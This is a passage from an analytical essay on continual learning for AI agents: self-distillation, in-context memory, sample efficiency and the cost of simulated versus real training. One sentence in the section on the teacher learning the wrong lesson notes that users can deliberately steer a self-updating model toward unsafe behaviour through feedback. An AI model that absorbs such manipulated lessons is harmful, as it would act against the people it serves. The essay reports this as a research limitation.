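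*Self-Distilled RLVR* proposes a remedy called RLSD, which brings back the grader. The grader's score determines whether an attempt is reinforced or discouraged, and the teacher affects only which tokens get more of the credit or blame. Across five visual reasoning benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 51.5%, plain self-distillation 52.5%, SDPO 52.7%, GRPO 53.9% and RLSD 56.2%. In *CEPO* (2026), plain self-distillation and SDPO did worse, scoring below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. *DemoPSD* (2026) lists other partial remedies, such as using the privileged teacher only on the hardest problems.

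These findings may not contradict the gains in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, because the conditions differed. Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher error messages and often had only the student's own successful attempts to use as examples. In plain self-distillation, Yang and colleagues gave the teacher solutions from a 235-billion-parameter model. They also followed the original recipes and set the learning rate ten times higher for self-distillation than for GRPO, which may have sped up the decline.

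### Models that reason before answering

A teacher that already knows the answer has little need to explore alternatives or check its work. Its student could learn to skip those steps even though the student still needs them. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. They consider this an improvement, because accuracy was higher and the longer answers often repeated the same reasoning. On harder problems, though, some of the missing steps might have been useful.

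The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which writes out long reasoning, on medical questions paired with only short answers. Supervised training reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, whereas self-distillation raised it to 43.7% and shortened the reasoning only slightly. But they had difficulty getting a model that did not reason at length to do so. *iSDFT* (2026) cites another 2026 paper whose title is a question about why self-distillation sometimes degrades reasoning.

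### When the teacher learned the wrong lesson

Suppose an agent fails to post an invoice, changes the date, and succeeds on the second try. It concludes that the date was the problem, but the server had been restarting. Within that session, the mistake affects a few invoices. If the agent then becomes the teacher, the student will learn to change dates and will do so in every later session.

This kind of error doesn't show up in the loss, which measures only how closely the student matches the teacher. A weekly thumbs-up rating would reflect the error only if the user had noticed the altered dates. Users can also teach bad lessons on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method doesn't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

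The teacher doesn't have to be right most of the time. When Hübotter and colleagues showed it only the error messages, it solved 32.5% of the programming problems, slightly more than the untrained student's 27.9%. A student trained with this kind of feedback reached 39.9%. But during training, the student's attempts kept producing new error messages, which could correct the teacher's earlier misunderstandings. After a finished session, the agent gets no further evidence about why the invoice went through.

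Self-distillation works less well with weak models because they make worse teachers. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on science questions, it did worse than supervised training with a 3-billion-parameter model, but about four points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter model. Hübotter and colleagues found a similar pattern. If the pattern continues, the method should work better on frontier models, though a more capable model could also learn more from hidden solutions.

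### What the model loses

Weight updates can damage skills unrelated to the session. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents and tested what the model knew about the company and how well it followed instructions.

| Training | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% general chat | 36% | 79% |
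| The same mixture, then distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

Training only on documents removed almost half of the model's ability to follow instructions. In the last row, using the original model as the teacher on general requests restored most of what the update damaged. A developer could alternate between teaching new material and repairing old skills.

On-policy self-distillation does less damage in the first place, probably because the student trains on text it was already likely to write. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to teach one model three skills in turn (science questions, tool use and medical reasoning), and the model kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones. With supervised training, each skill declined once training moved on to the next.

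The model still lost some of its other abilities in Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiment, where its average score on unrelated benchmarks fell from 43.5 to 42.4 after SDPO and to 41.8 after GRPO. Losing one point is worthwhile for a large improvement in programming, but a model that updated itself every week could not keep losing a point each time. Learning three skills in a row is also a short test for an agent that is supposed to keep learning for years.

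### From small models to products

The self-distillation experiments used models with roughly 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on benchmarks, games and simulated conversations. None tested whether updating an agent's weights after a week of work at one company improved its work there the next week.

The Qwen team's report is evidence that a major developer uses on-policy distillation, but with a separate, larger model as the teacher. The work on self-distillation comes mainly from universities, Microsoft Research and smaller companies. This work doesn't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their models on what the models learned in individual sessions.

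## The case that context and memory are enough

If a model could keep a whole week of work in its context, a company might not need to update the model's weights afterward. A lab would train a general agent in simulated environments, freeze its weights, and let it learn each new job by reading. Training in simulation could then continue even if nobody worked out how to update weights from live work.

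Anthropic's Dario Amodei made this case to Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thinks broad training and learning in context may together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He isn't certain, and Anthropic is also working on models that learn continually.

### What an agent can learn by reading

Amodei compares learning in context to human learning on the job, though he considers it a little weaker and shorter-lived. He says a million tokens can hold days' worth of human learning. His main example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's codebase, whereas a coding agent reads it into its context. Unfamiliarity with the code ranks low among the complaints he sees about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

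Patel replied that a codebase is a memory programmers have already written down, and that few other jobs have one. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Models do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, and he can't coach them as he would an employee. Amodei expects a capable agent to study Patel's past interviews and the history of edits, read what viewers write online, and question Patel and his staff. He guessed this was one to three years away.

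Both men's examples suggest that context works well when someone has written down the relevant knowledge. They disagree about how much of the knowledge needed for an ordinary job an agent could find in records or learn by asking. For example, the phone call that led an accountant to change an invoice date would not appear in any file.

### How much memory six months would take

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* repeats the common view that new employees take six months to become worth their cost. If a million tokens cover one working week, six months would take 26 million tokens.

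The difficulty is that a model stores numbers for every token it reads, so that it can refer back to them. This store is the key-value cache. Patel calculates that for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, it grows by 320 kilobytes per token. The figure follows from the model's design. Each of its 80 layers stores 8 keys, which later tokens use to find this one, and 8 values, which hold what they can take from it. Each key or value has 128 numbers of two bytes, so the total is

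80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

Pretraining left far less behind. Llama's 70 billion weights of 16 bits each had to absorb 15 trillion tokens:

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The cache therefore takes up about 35 million times as much space per token as the weights do.

At this rate, one million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's own weights. Six months of tokens for a single user would need about 8.3 terabytes. An agent that watched its screen as video, at a million tokens an hour, would take in about a billion tokens over six months of 40-hour weeks and need over 330 terabytes.

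A compressed memory might still work, even though storing everything in full detail clearly takes a lot of space. The ratio compares an uncompressed record of one job with an average over 15 trillion tokens, most of which the model never needed to remember exactly. The size of the cache also depends on the model's design. Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads, the parts that use information from earlier tokens, and they share 8 sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the cache would be eight times as large. A further fifty-fold reduction would shrink the cache for six months to about 166 gigabytes, close to the size of the model's weights.

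Patel himself mentions sparse attention and cache compaction as working ideas, and doubts that architecture is the main obstacle. With sparse attention, the model uses only some of the earlier tokens to process each new one. This saves computation, though the model may still have to store the whole cache. Compaction replaces the cache with a smaller one. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually test compaction by checking whether the model still behaves as it did with the full context. Such tests can't show whether an agent would keep getting better at a job for months.

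Amodei calls longer contexts an engineering problem, because labs have to train models on long inputs and then find the memory to serve them. Training on longer inputs would mean fewer attempts for the same compute, a tradeoff Patel asked about. An agent may also need practice on tasks long enough to fill its context, which would make simulated environments more expensive.

### Notes that a person can read and delete

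The text takes up very little space. A token is about four characters of English, so 26 million tokens would fit in roughly 100 megabytes. An agent can leave this text on disk and retrieve the passages it needs, or write itself short notes. It can use a new note on the next task, without training.

Notes are also easier to correct than weights. The agent that wrongly concluded it had to change invoice dates might write this down as a rule, and an accountant could read the rule and delete it. If a weight update had taught the agent the same habit, the developer would have to train it away, or return to older weights and lose whatever the model had learned since.

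Patel doubts that an agent can build up skills this way. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once and then write down what went wrong for the next beginner. The comparison works best for skills that people can't put into words. But an agent that already knows how to use a browser may mostly lack facts, which notes can supply, as the one-page note in the Memphis simulation did.

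Even failed attempts can produce useful notes. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) describes ECHO, a method that prompts the model to identify what else it could have achieved with what it saw. When an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way, ECHO wrote and saved directions to the star. If it already has directions to the same object, it keeps the shorter version. Reflexion, an older method that has the model criticise its own attempt, produced the advice that the agent should improve its spatial awareness.

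Hu and colleagues tested ECHO with GPT-4o in ten grid worlds, each with four rooms and four objects. The agent received 16 requests per world, and everything returned to its starting place after each one. ECHO earned 80% more reward than an agent without notes and 42% more than the next best method. The researchers also had an agent follow 40 of the rewritten plans, and it reached the goal with 34. Only two of the six failures came from impossible steps in the plan.

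The results were less clear in a simulated office, where the agent had to find out which colleagues had the information it needed. A question typically took eight messages, and ECHO saved about 1.6 per question, but Reflexion's answers were slightly more accurate. ECHO is suitable for real work because it needs no grader. However, it favors shorter directions, so it could keep a wrong shortcut, and objects in a real office don't return to their places between tasks.

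### Keeping everything or choosing what to remember

*Continual Learning Bench* compares agents that keep their full history with agents that manage a memory. Its six tasks include querying a database, forecasting sales and playing poker. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The database uses obscure names and lists prices in cents for some products and in dollars for others. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

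To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa and colleagues also run each agent without its earlier experience and calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that improves from 40 to 55 out of 100 has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

| System | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
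| Claude Code, which compacts long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, which compacts long histories | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
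| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Keeping the whole history worked about as well as any method of selecting memories, or better. Asawa and colleagues conclude that it beats dedicated memory systems, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error range from about 3 to 9 points. These results support Amodei's confidence in context more than the use of notes and retrieval. But each task has only tens of problems, so the history is much shorter than six months of work. Notes may become more useful once the history no longer fits in context.

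Even the best agent achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often held on to early mistakes after feedback showed they were wrong. With its full history, Sonnet 4.6 gained almost nothing in poker, epidemiology or work on a codebase. The codebase result doesn't necessarily count against Amodei, since an agent without earlier experience can still read the code. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may learn more from the same history.

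### A small layer that learns which tool to use

A developer can also leave the language model frozen and train only the part that picks the next action. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, do this for agents that choose from a fixed list of tools. Just before each choice, their method takes the model's internal state, a list of numbers u that reflects the task and the steps so far. It then gives each tool a a score:

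score = θₐ · u + α × √(uᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ u)

The first term predicts how useful the tool will be, using numbers θₐ that the method adjusts after each choice. The second term is a bonus for tools the agent has rarely tried in similar situations. Aₐ records those earlier trials, and α controls the size of the bonus. If u were the single number 1, the bonus would start at α and fall to α/2 after three trials and α/10 after 99. The agent therefore tries unfamiliar tools early and later settles on those that worked.

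Yu and colleagues tested OLIVIA with Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B on four benchmarks. They measured F1, which is high only if the agent picks most of the right tools and few wrong ones. On BFCL, the tool-use benchmark, OLIVIA raised Qwen's score from 0.272 to 0.366, while CLIN, a method that updates written notes after every task, raised it to 0.307. OLIVIA beat CLIN in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

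But after every choice, OLIVIA was told whether the tool was on a list of correct ones, and a real office wouldn't provide that feedback. In a test on artificial data, a version that was given only the final result scored 0.323, compared with 0.536 for one that received feedback at each step. OLIVIA also can't learn facts or change how the model reasons. It is best suited to an agent that makes the same kinds of choice many times and soon finds out whether they were right.

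### Context, weights or both

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four settings: bugs in one code repository, file management in simulated apps, temperature measurements in a text-based laboratory, and faulty queries to one database. The agent worked through each setting's tasks one at a time, in five different orders. It first made 16 attempts at each task, and only these counted towards its score. Before moving on to the next task, it could learn from these and from further attempts.

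The agent learned in context by rereading its earlier attempts, up to a limit of about 76,000 tokens. It learned in weights by training a small adapter with GRPO or with SDPO, the self-distillation method described earlier. The table gives success rates for the context method with the highest average, which kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts once the context was full.

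| Setting | No learning | SDPO | GRPO | Context | Context and SDPO | Context and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 13.4% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 35.2% | 37.6% |
| Apps | 57.7% | 44.8% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 19.2% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 50.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 27.8% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 30.6% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 27.1% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 48.2% | 51.6% |

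Context alone improved the average by 20.6 points, two and a half times as much as GRPO alone. Adding GRPO to this context method improved the average by another 2.2 points, little more than the uncertainty in the averages. Adding it to a context method that also kept failed attempts gained 6.3 points and helped in all 20 combinations of setting and task order.

Self-distillation did poorly here, although it had easily beaten keeping earlier attempts in the context in the CLaaS experiment. The tasks were very different. CLaaS also reused its stored attempts many times, while Mirtaheri and colleagues made only three SDPO updates per task, compared with eight for GRPO. Neither experiment shows which channel is better in general.

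Both channels also had advantages that live work lacks. The agent could try each task 16 times from the same starting point, and a grader identified the successful attempts that went into its context.

With earlier attempts in its context, the agent spent less time looking things up. In the app tasks, it almost stopped reading documentation. But it also skipped checks that each new task required. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally between the user and three roommates. In one attempt, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate and finished without reading the requests back. After GRPO training, an agent with the same kind of context calculated the correct $29.75 and checked all three requests before finishing. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, while the agent that learned only in context succeeded in 10 of 16.

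Weight updates may also matter more once the context is full. In the code repository, when the agent also kept failed attempts, its context filled up after about four of the 22 tasks. From the sixth task onwards, the agent that also trained with GRPO solved 43.5%, compared with 39.2% for the one that didn't. Updates made before the context filled up may explain some of the difference.

Mirtaheri and colleagues then retested one agent, which had learned through both its memory and its weights, on the same repository tasks. It solved 43.8% of them with both, 32.1% with the trained weights alone and 23.6% with the memory alone. The agent had seen these tasks before, so the scores may partly reflect remembered solutions, but neither the memory nor the weights had stored everything it learned.

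## How sample efficiency changes the choice

An agent can learn from a single correction in its context, but it may need hundreds or thousands of attempts to learn the same thing through weight updates. Sample efficiency, or how much an agent improves per unit of experience, is therefore usually much higher in context than in training.

How much a lab needs simulators depends largely on how many attempts its models need to learn a task, because the main advantage of simulators is supplying attempts in bulk. A model that could learn a job from fifty attempts could make them at work instead of in a simulator. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that models will need this efficiency to become good at most fields, because the data in those fields is so sparse and idiosyncratic.

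### Where "one-millionth" comes from

Patel's claim that models in training are a millionth as efficient as people has a rough basis in another of his essays, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood, and he puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total. A factor of a million would require 200 trillion, which is towards the top of his range.

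The ratio also depends on what counts as data. Patel estimates that counting sights and sounds would bring a person's total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the ratio to between 100 and 10,000. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a child's sensory data may match or exceed a frontier model's whole training set. Patel replies that people born blind or deaf take in far less and are just as intelligent. That is a good reason to doubt that the volume of sensory data explains human learning, although a blind child can still handle objects and find out what happens when she drops them.

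The LessWrong post makes a better argument about prior knowledge, citing a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys or monsters. Players took more than twenty minutes to finish the disguised game, compared with under two for the normal one, because much of their speed had come from what they already knew. A pretrained language model also knows a great deal before it starts a new job, so comparing how much it and a person have read reveals little about how many attempts it needs to learn that job.

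Patel thinks the gap remains even then. An educated programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another language, whereas labs hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want to teach a model. But labs want a product that works for millions of customers, so their spending on experts doesn't show how little data would have been enough for one customer.

Larger models need less data, which suggests another way to close the gap. To test this, Patel uses a formula from a 2022 paper known as Chinchilla, which predicts a model's error after pretraining:

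loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If a developer divides its compute optimally between size and data, the middle term is β/α times the last one. With the paper's exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), that is about 0.82. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so its last term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. Size alone therefore can't explain a gap of thousands. However, the formula describes today's models predicting text, so it doesn't show what another learning method could do.

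### At most one bit per attempt

Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives a model very little to learn from. If a model passes a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 5% it is 0.29 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08, because the model nearly always fails and another failure is hardly news. The length of the attempt makes no difference.

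Pretraining, by contrast, tests the model's prediction at every token. Ord estimates that a token offers up to 16 bits of information at the start, when the model can predict nothing, and about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a mathematics problem may take 10,000 tokens and yield at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, and a long software task may take a million tokens. From such figures, Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

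The same ceiling applies to live work, where attempts are scarcer than computing power. If a company handles 500 cases of some kind in a year and records only whether each one went well, the scores contain at most 500 bits of information, or about 63 bytes, the size of a short sentence in plain text. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the year's scores contain about 18 bytes.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may not learn everything pretraining offers either. Graders can also award partial credit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Much of what pretraining teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He guesses that reinforcement learning will keep producing great depth in the tasks labs choose, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with each new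 GPT model.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results, rather than theoretical limits, to estimate that a developer must increase reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold to get the same gain as letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. Such increases were practical while labs were starting from very little, but he expects them to become impractical soon.

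### Fewer bits, but about the right thing

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay labelled as speculative, replies that most of the bits in pretraining concern wording that doesn't affect whether a task succeeds, so they are noise for anyone who only wants the task done. The score in reinforcement learning measures only whether the task succeeds. The essay reports that a model learns less from imitating its own successful attempts token by token than from reinforcement learning, although it should learn more if the amount of information were decisive. It adds that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps.

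Ten steps may still require a lot of experience. Each step of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used 512 attempts, so ten steps would use 5,120. A company with 500 cases a year would need about ten years to supply that many. The essay makes a good case that reinforcement learning gets a lot out of each weight update, which matters when attempts are easy to generate. It gives much less reason for confidence about learning from real work, where each attempt happens only once.

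Thinking Machines compared sparse and dense feedback in training. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which gives one score per attempt, then used the result as a teacher for the original model, which received feedback on every token. The second run took fewer than 10 updates instead of 70 and used 50 to 100 times less compute. Both runs started from the same model and reached about the same level, so this is fairly strong evidence for Ord's view that such sparse feedback slows learning. However, most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into finding out how to solve the problems, which the teacher had already done.

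Ord's formula also implies that a model learns fastest from tasks it passes half the time. *DARE* (2026) found that choosing such tasks speeds up training but adds little to final accuracy, so the number of bits seems to be a better guide to how quickly a model learns than to how good it becomes.

### What size and a better start are worth

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured how efficiency changes with size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to about 50,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO, and found that the share of wrong answers on new problems, L, fell with the amount of training data, D, in a regular way:

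log L = −k × log D + constant

The coefficient k is the model's learning efficiency, and small differences in it matter a great deal. If k were 0.1, halving the errors would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. If it were 0.2, it would take 32 times as much. (These two values are only examples.) The researchers describe how k depends on the number of parameters, N, as

k = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

so a model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum efficiency, and further growth brings less and less. In their experiments, efficiency rose with size throughout, but the gains became small above 32 billion parameters. Llama 3 models followed the same kind of curve. If it also holds for much larger models doing office work, which nobody has shown, labs can't count on size to make their models learn from a few hundred attempts.

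Among small models, tool-using agents show a similar benefit from size. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), models with 7 billion parameters learned faster and more steadily than models with 1.5 or 3 billion. With only a final success score to learn from, the smallest model hardly improved at first.

A model's skill before reinforcement learning may matter even more. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with very small models in a text game. In the game, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams, and sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The best policy for a typical chest is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer. The researchers wrote all 9 million training games, so they could control how often a model had seen a player switch at the right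 time.

When switching was rare, a training run usually learned it for every kind of obstacle or for none. What predicted the outcome was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win:

expected successful groups = number of groups × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

where q is the chance that one attempt succeeds this way before training, and n is the number of attempts in a group. (The formula is for problems of equal difficulty.) About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning to switch, about 10 gave it one chance in ten, and about 80 gave it nine in ten.

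A run that starts with a lower q needs many more attempts to reach the threshold. With groups of 16, it takes about 1,000 attempts to average 35 successful groups if q is 5%, about 3,800 if q is 1%, and about 35,000 if q is 0.1%. The threshold of 35 came from models with at most 85 million parameters and changed with the training recipe, so the ratios are more informative than the totals. Training that fell short of the threshold did harm, because the model kept earning rewards with the key and its already small probability of using the hammer fell by a quarter to a half.

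Large groups also use attempts less efficiently. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs succeeded when the groups had 4 or 16 attempts, but only 1 of 10 when they had 256. A large group is more likely to contain a success, but a second success in the same group adds little, and the same total allows fewer groups.

Larger models depend on their starting point in the same way. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that the more often a model could solve a problem within several attempts before reinforcement learning, the better it did afterwards. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026), models learned faster during reinforcement learning and reached higher final accuracy when fine-tuning had first raised their chance of solving hard problems. The algorithm also matters. On a maze task in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026),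 GRPO failed to learn reliably when early successes were rare, and the paper's own method, TailRL, had its largest advantage in those cases.

Reusing data reduces the need for new tasks, but not always for new attempts. Tan and colleagues found that a model trained on the same problems up to 25 times did not do significantly worse than one trained on an equal amount of fresh data, though they saw overfitting at 100. But the model made new attempts at the problem each time, which isn't possible with a company's past cases. In the CLaaS experiment, where the agent got only one attempt at each situation, ordinary reinforcement learning improved as Fallah and colleagues kept stored attempts in use for longer, up to 25 updates, but became unstable at 50.

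### Two hours of Atari

The best-known example of learning from few attempts is EfficientZero, the game-playing system that encouraged Patel's idea of dreaming. The LessWrong post reports results for its successor, EfficientZero V2, on a test that allows 100,000 actions in each Atari game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It did much worse on games that give a reward only after long exploration, and office projects are more like those games than like Pong.

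EfficientZero learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead before it acts. Patel writes that it simulates dozens of steps for every step in the real game. At 30 per step, it would simulate 3 million steps alongside 100,000 real ones. The newer version also goes back over old experience as its model improves, which gives it better targets to learn from.

Whether this counts as sample efficiency depends on why one asks. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains learn and who commented on the LessWrong post, thinks imagined games should count when people compare AI with brains. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, trained on 40 million games against itself, and he would consider that number important even if nearly all the games had taken place "in its head". For a company with 500 cases a year, however, the difference between real and imagined attempts matters a great deal, because imagined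 attempts require only computing.

Dreamer 4, a system for playing Minecraft, learned a model of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded video, practised inside that model, and became the first agent to obtain diamonds without ever playing the real game in training. Earlier systems used 100 times as much data and did worse. The model needed the players' keystrokes and mouse movements for only 100 of those hours to learn most of how actions change the game. However, the physics of Minecraft are the same for every player, while a model shared across companies would have to learn how they differ.

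### Waiting for a different kind of learner

Some researchers think current methods will never be efficient enough. In *More learning, less data*, Gu hopes for models that learn more from less, and says many people who work on pretraining believe larger models and datasets are reaching diminishing returns. Sutton's Oak Lab is also pursuing a new kind of learner, and plans to build agents that learn as they operate.

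Byrnes expects a new algorithm to make a very large difference. He guesses that "one consumer gaming GPU" could train an AI from scratch and run it as capably and as fast as a person. He points out that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argues that if one existed, Waymo and Tesla would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did.

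The LessWrong post is more optimistic about existing methods. Its author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience and a few ordinary refinements, could learn to drive as well as a person. He or she also attributes part of the driving gap to hardware. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, while the servers that typically run a frontier language model have about 1,128, so the car has to use a much smaller and less efficient learner.

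Progress so far has been more modest. In one experiment described in the post, researchers first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns, grids whose cells change according to hidden rules. The model then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. In another, a model learned to write new documents from related ones in its own training set. Adding these documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. These gains are useful but far from a factor of a thousand, and according to the post, most further ones will probably require more computing for each real example.

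A breakthrough in sample efficiency could spread quickly. One commenter on the post notes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became central to every frontier model within one year, 2025. A lab that takes this possibility seriously has reason to buy environments that will recoup their cost with its next model, and to avoid building ones that would take a decade to do so.

### When real attempts are cheaper

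A simple cost model shows what greater efficiency would change. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a lab wants to teach a model a skill that takes n attempts. Simulation costs F to build and s per attempt, and real work costs r per attempt, mostly for a person to check the result and repair mistakes. The totals are

simulation: F + n × s
real work: n × r

and they are equal when n = F/(r − s). With F = $300,000, one interviewee's price for a copy of Slack, and assumed values of s = $1 and r = $20, that is 300,000/19, or about 15,800 attempts. Real work is cheaper below that number and simulation above it.

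A company can also run out of real attempts. The last column of the table assumes that it produces 500 a year.

| Attempts needed | Cost in simulation | Cost in real work | Time at one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $300,500 | $10,000 | 1 year |
| 5,000 | $305,000 | $100,000 | 10 years |
| 15,800 | $315,800 | $316,000 | 32 years |
| 100,000 | $400,000 | $2,000,000 | 200 years |

For a skill that takes 5,000 attempts, real work costs a third as much, but few companies would wait ten years to collect them. A company that wants results within a year can teach the model only what it can learn from 500 attempts. That may be enough to correct a habit, though Recap's robot took 1,200 attempts to learn to fold shirts with the collar facing up. Ten companies with the same kind of work could together supply 5,000 attempts a year if they agreed to share them.

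A real attempt can also cost much less than $20. For example, Cursor's customers pay to use the model whose behaviour Cursor then trains on. If r falls below s, training on real work is cheaper at any volume, and only the supply of attempts and the quality of the feedback limit it.

If a better algorithm cut the attempts needed for every skill to a tenth, a company could use its own yearly work to teach an agent skills that now take between 500 and 5,000 attempts. This would also cost less than teaching them in a simulator, so the company would no longer need one for these skills. Agents already don't need a simulator for anything they can learn in context, which may take only a handful of attempts.

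A skill that used to take 100,000 attempts now takes 10,000. That is still 20 years of the company's work, so the skill stays in simulation, but it gets much cheaper to teach, especially counting the price of writing tasks. If a task costs $1,000 and the lab uses it for 64 attempts, it adds about $16 to the cost of each attempt. Teaching the skill then costs about $1.96 million before the improvement and $466,000 after it, because the lab needs about 156 tasks instead of 1,560. Task sellers would lose most of that business unless labs spent the savings on teaching more skills.

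In general, if sample efficiency improves by a factor of e and a company produces c attempts a year, training moves from simulation to real work for skills that used to need between c and e × c attempts. Harder skills are still trained in simulation, but at a lower price. This holds as long as c is below the break-even point, and here it is far below.

Sharing an environment changes that. If 300 skills can use the same copy of Slack, each skill's share of the building cost is only $1,000, and the break-even point falls from 15,800 attempts to 53 (again leaving out the price of tasks). With 32 or more skills, it is below 500, so cost becomes the limit instead of the supply of real attempts. A tenfold gain in efficiency would still make real work cheaper than simulation for skills that used to take between 53 and about 530 attempts, but a lab would save less than $1,000 on each. Labs therefore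 have good reason to keep simulating common software even if their models learn much faster. The cost of an environment that copies one company's unusual procedures, however, is spread over few skills.

A gap between simulation and reality raises the break-even point again. If an agent learns only a tenth as much from a simulated attempt as from a real one, the lab needs ten simulated attempts, costing $10 in total, to replace one real one. The break-even point for an unshared environment then rises to 300,000/(20 − 10), or 30,000. If the agent learns only a twentieth as much, simulation never becomes cheaper.

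Even with more simulated practice, the agent may still have to learn some things at work. If it needs m real attempts after the simulator, the break-even point becomes (F + m × r)/(r − s). With m = 400, the real attempts add $8,000. That is small next to $300,000, but with a shared cost of only $1,000 it raises the break-even point from 53 attempts to about 470.

Greater efficiency can also make a simulator worth building. Suppose a model needs 100,000 simulated attempts and then 4,000 real ones to learn a skill. A company with 500 cases a year would need eight years to supply the real attempts, too long for the simulator to be useful. If the model learns ten times as efficiently, it needs 10,000 simulated attempts and 400 real ones, and the company can supply the 400 within a year. Without the simulator, the more efficient model would still need 10,000 real attempts.

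## How far skills learned in simulation carry over to real work

The cost comparison in the last section assumed that a lab knows how many simulated attempts it takes to replace a real one. For office work, that number is a guess, and if nothing an agent learns carries over to real work, simulated attempts can't replace real ones, however cheap they are. The most useful evidence on how much carries over comes from experiments that change one part of the setting at a time.

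### The parts of the gap

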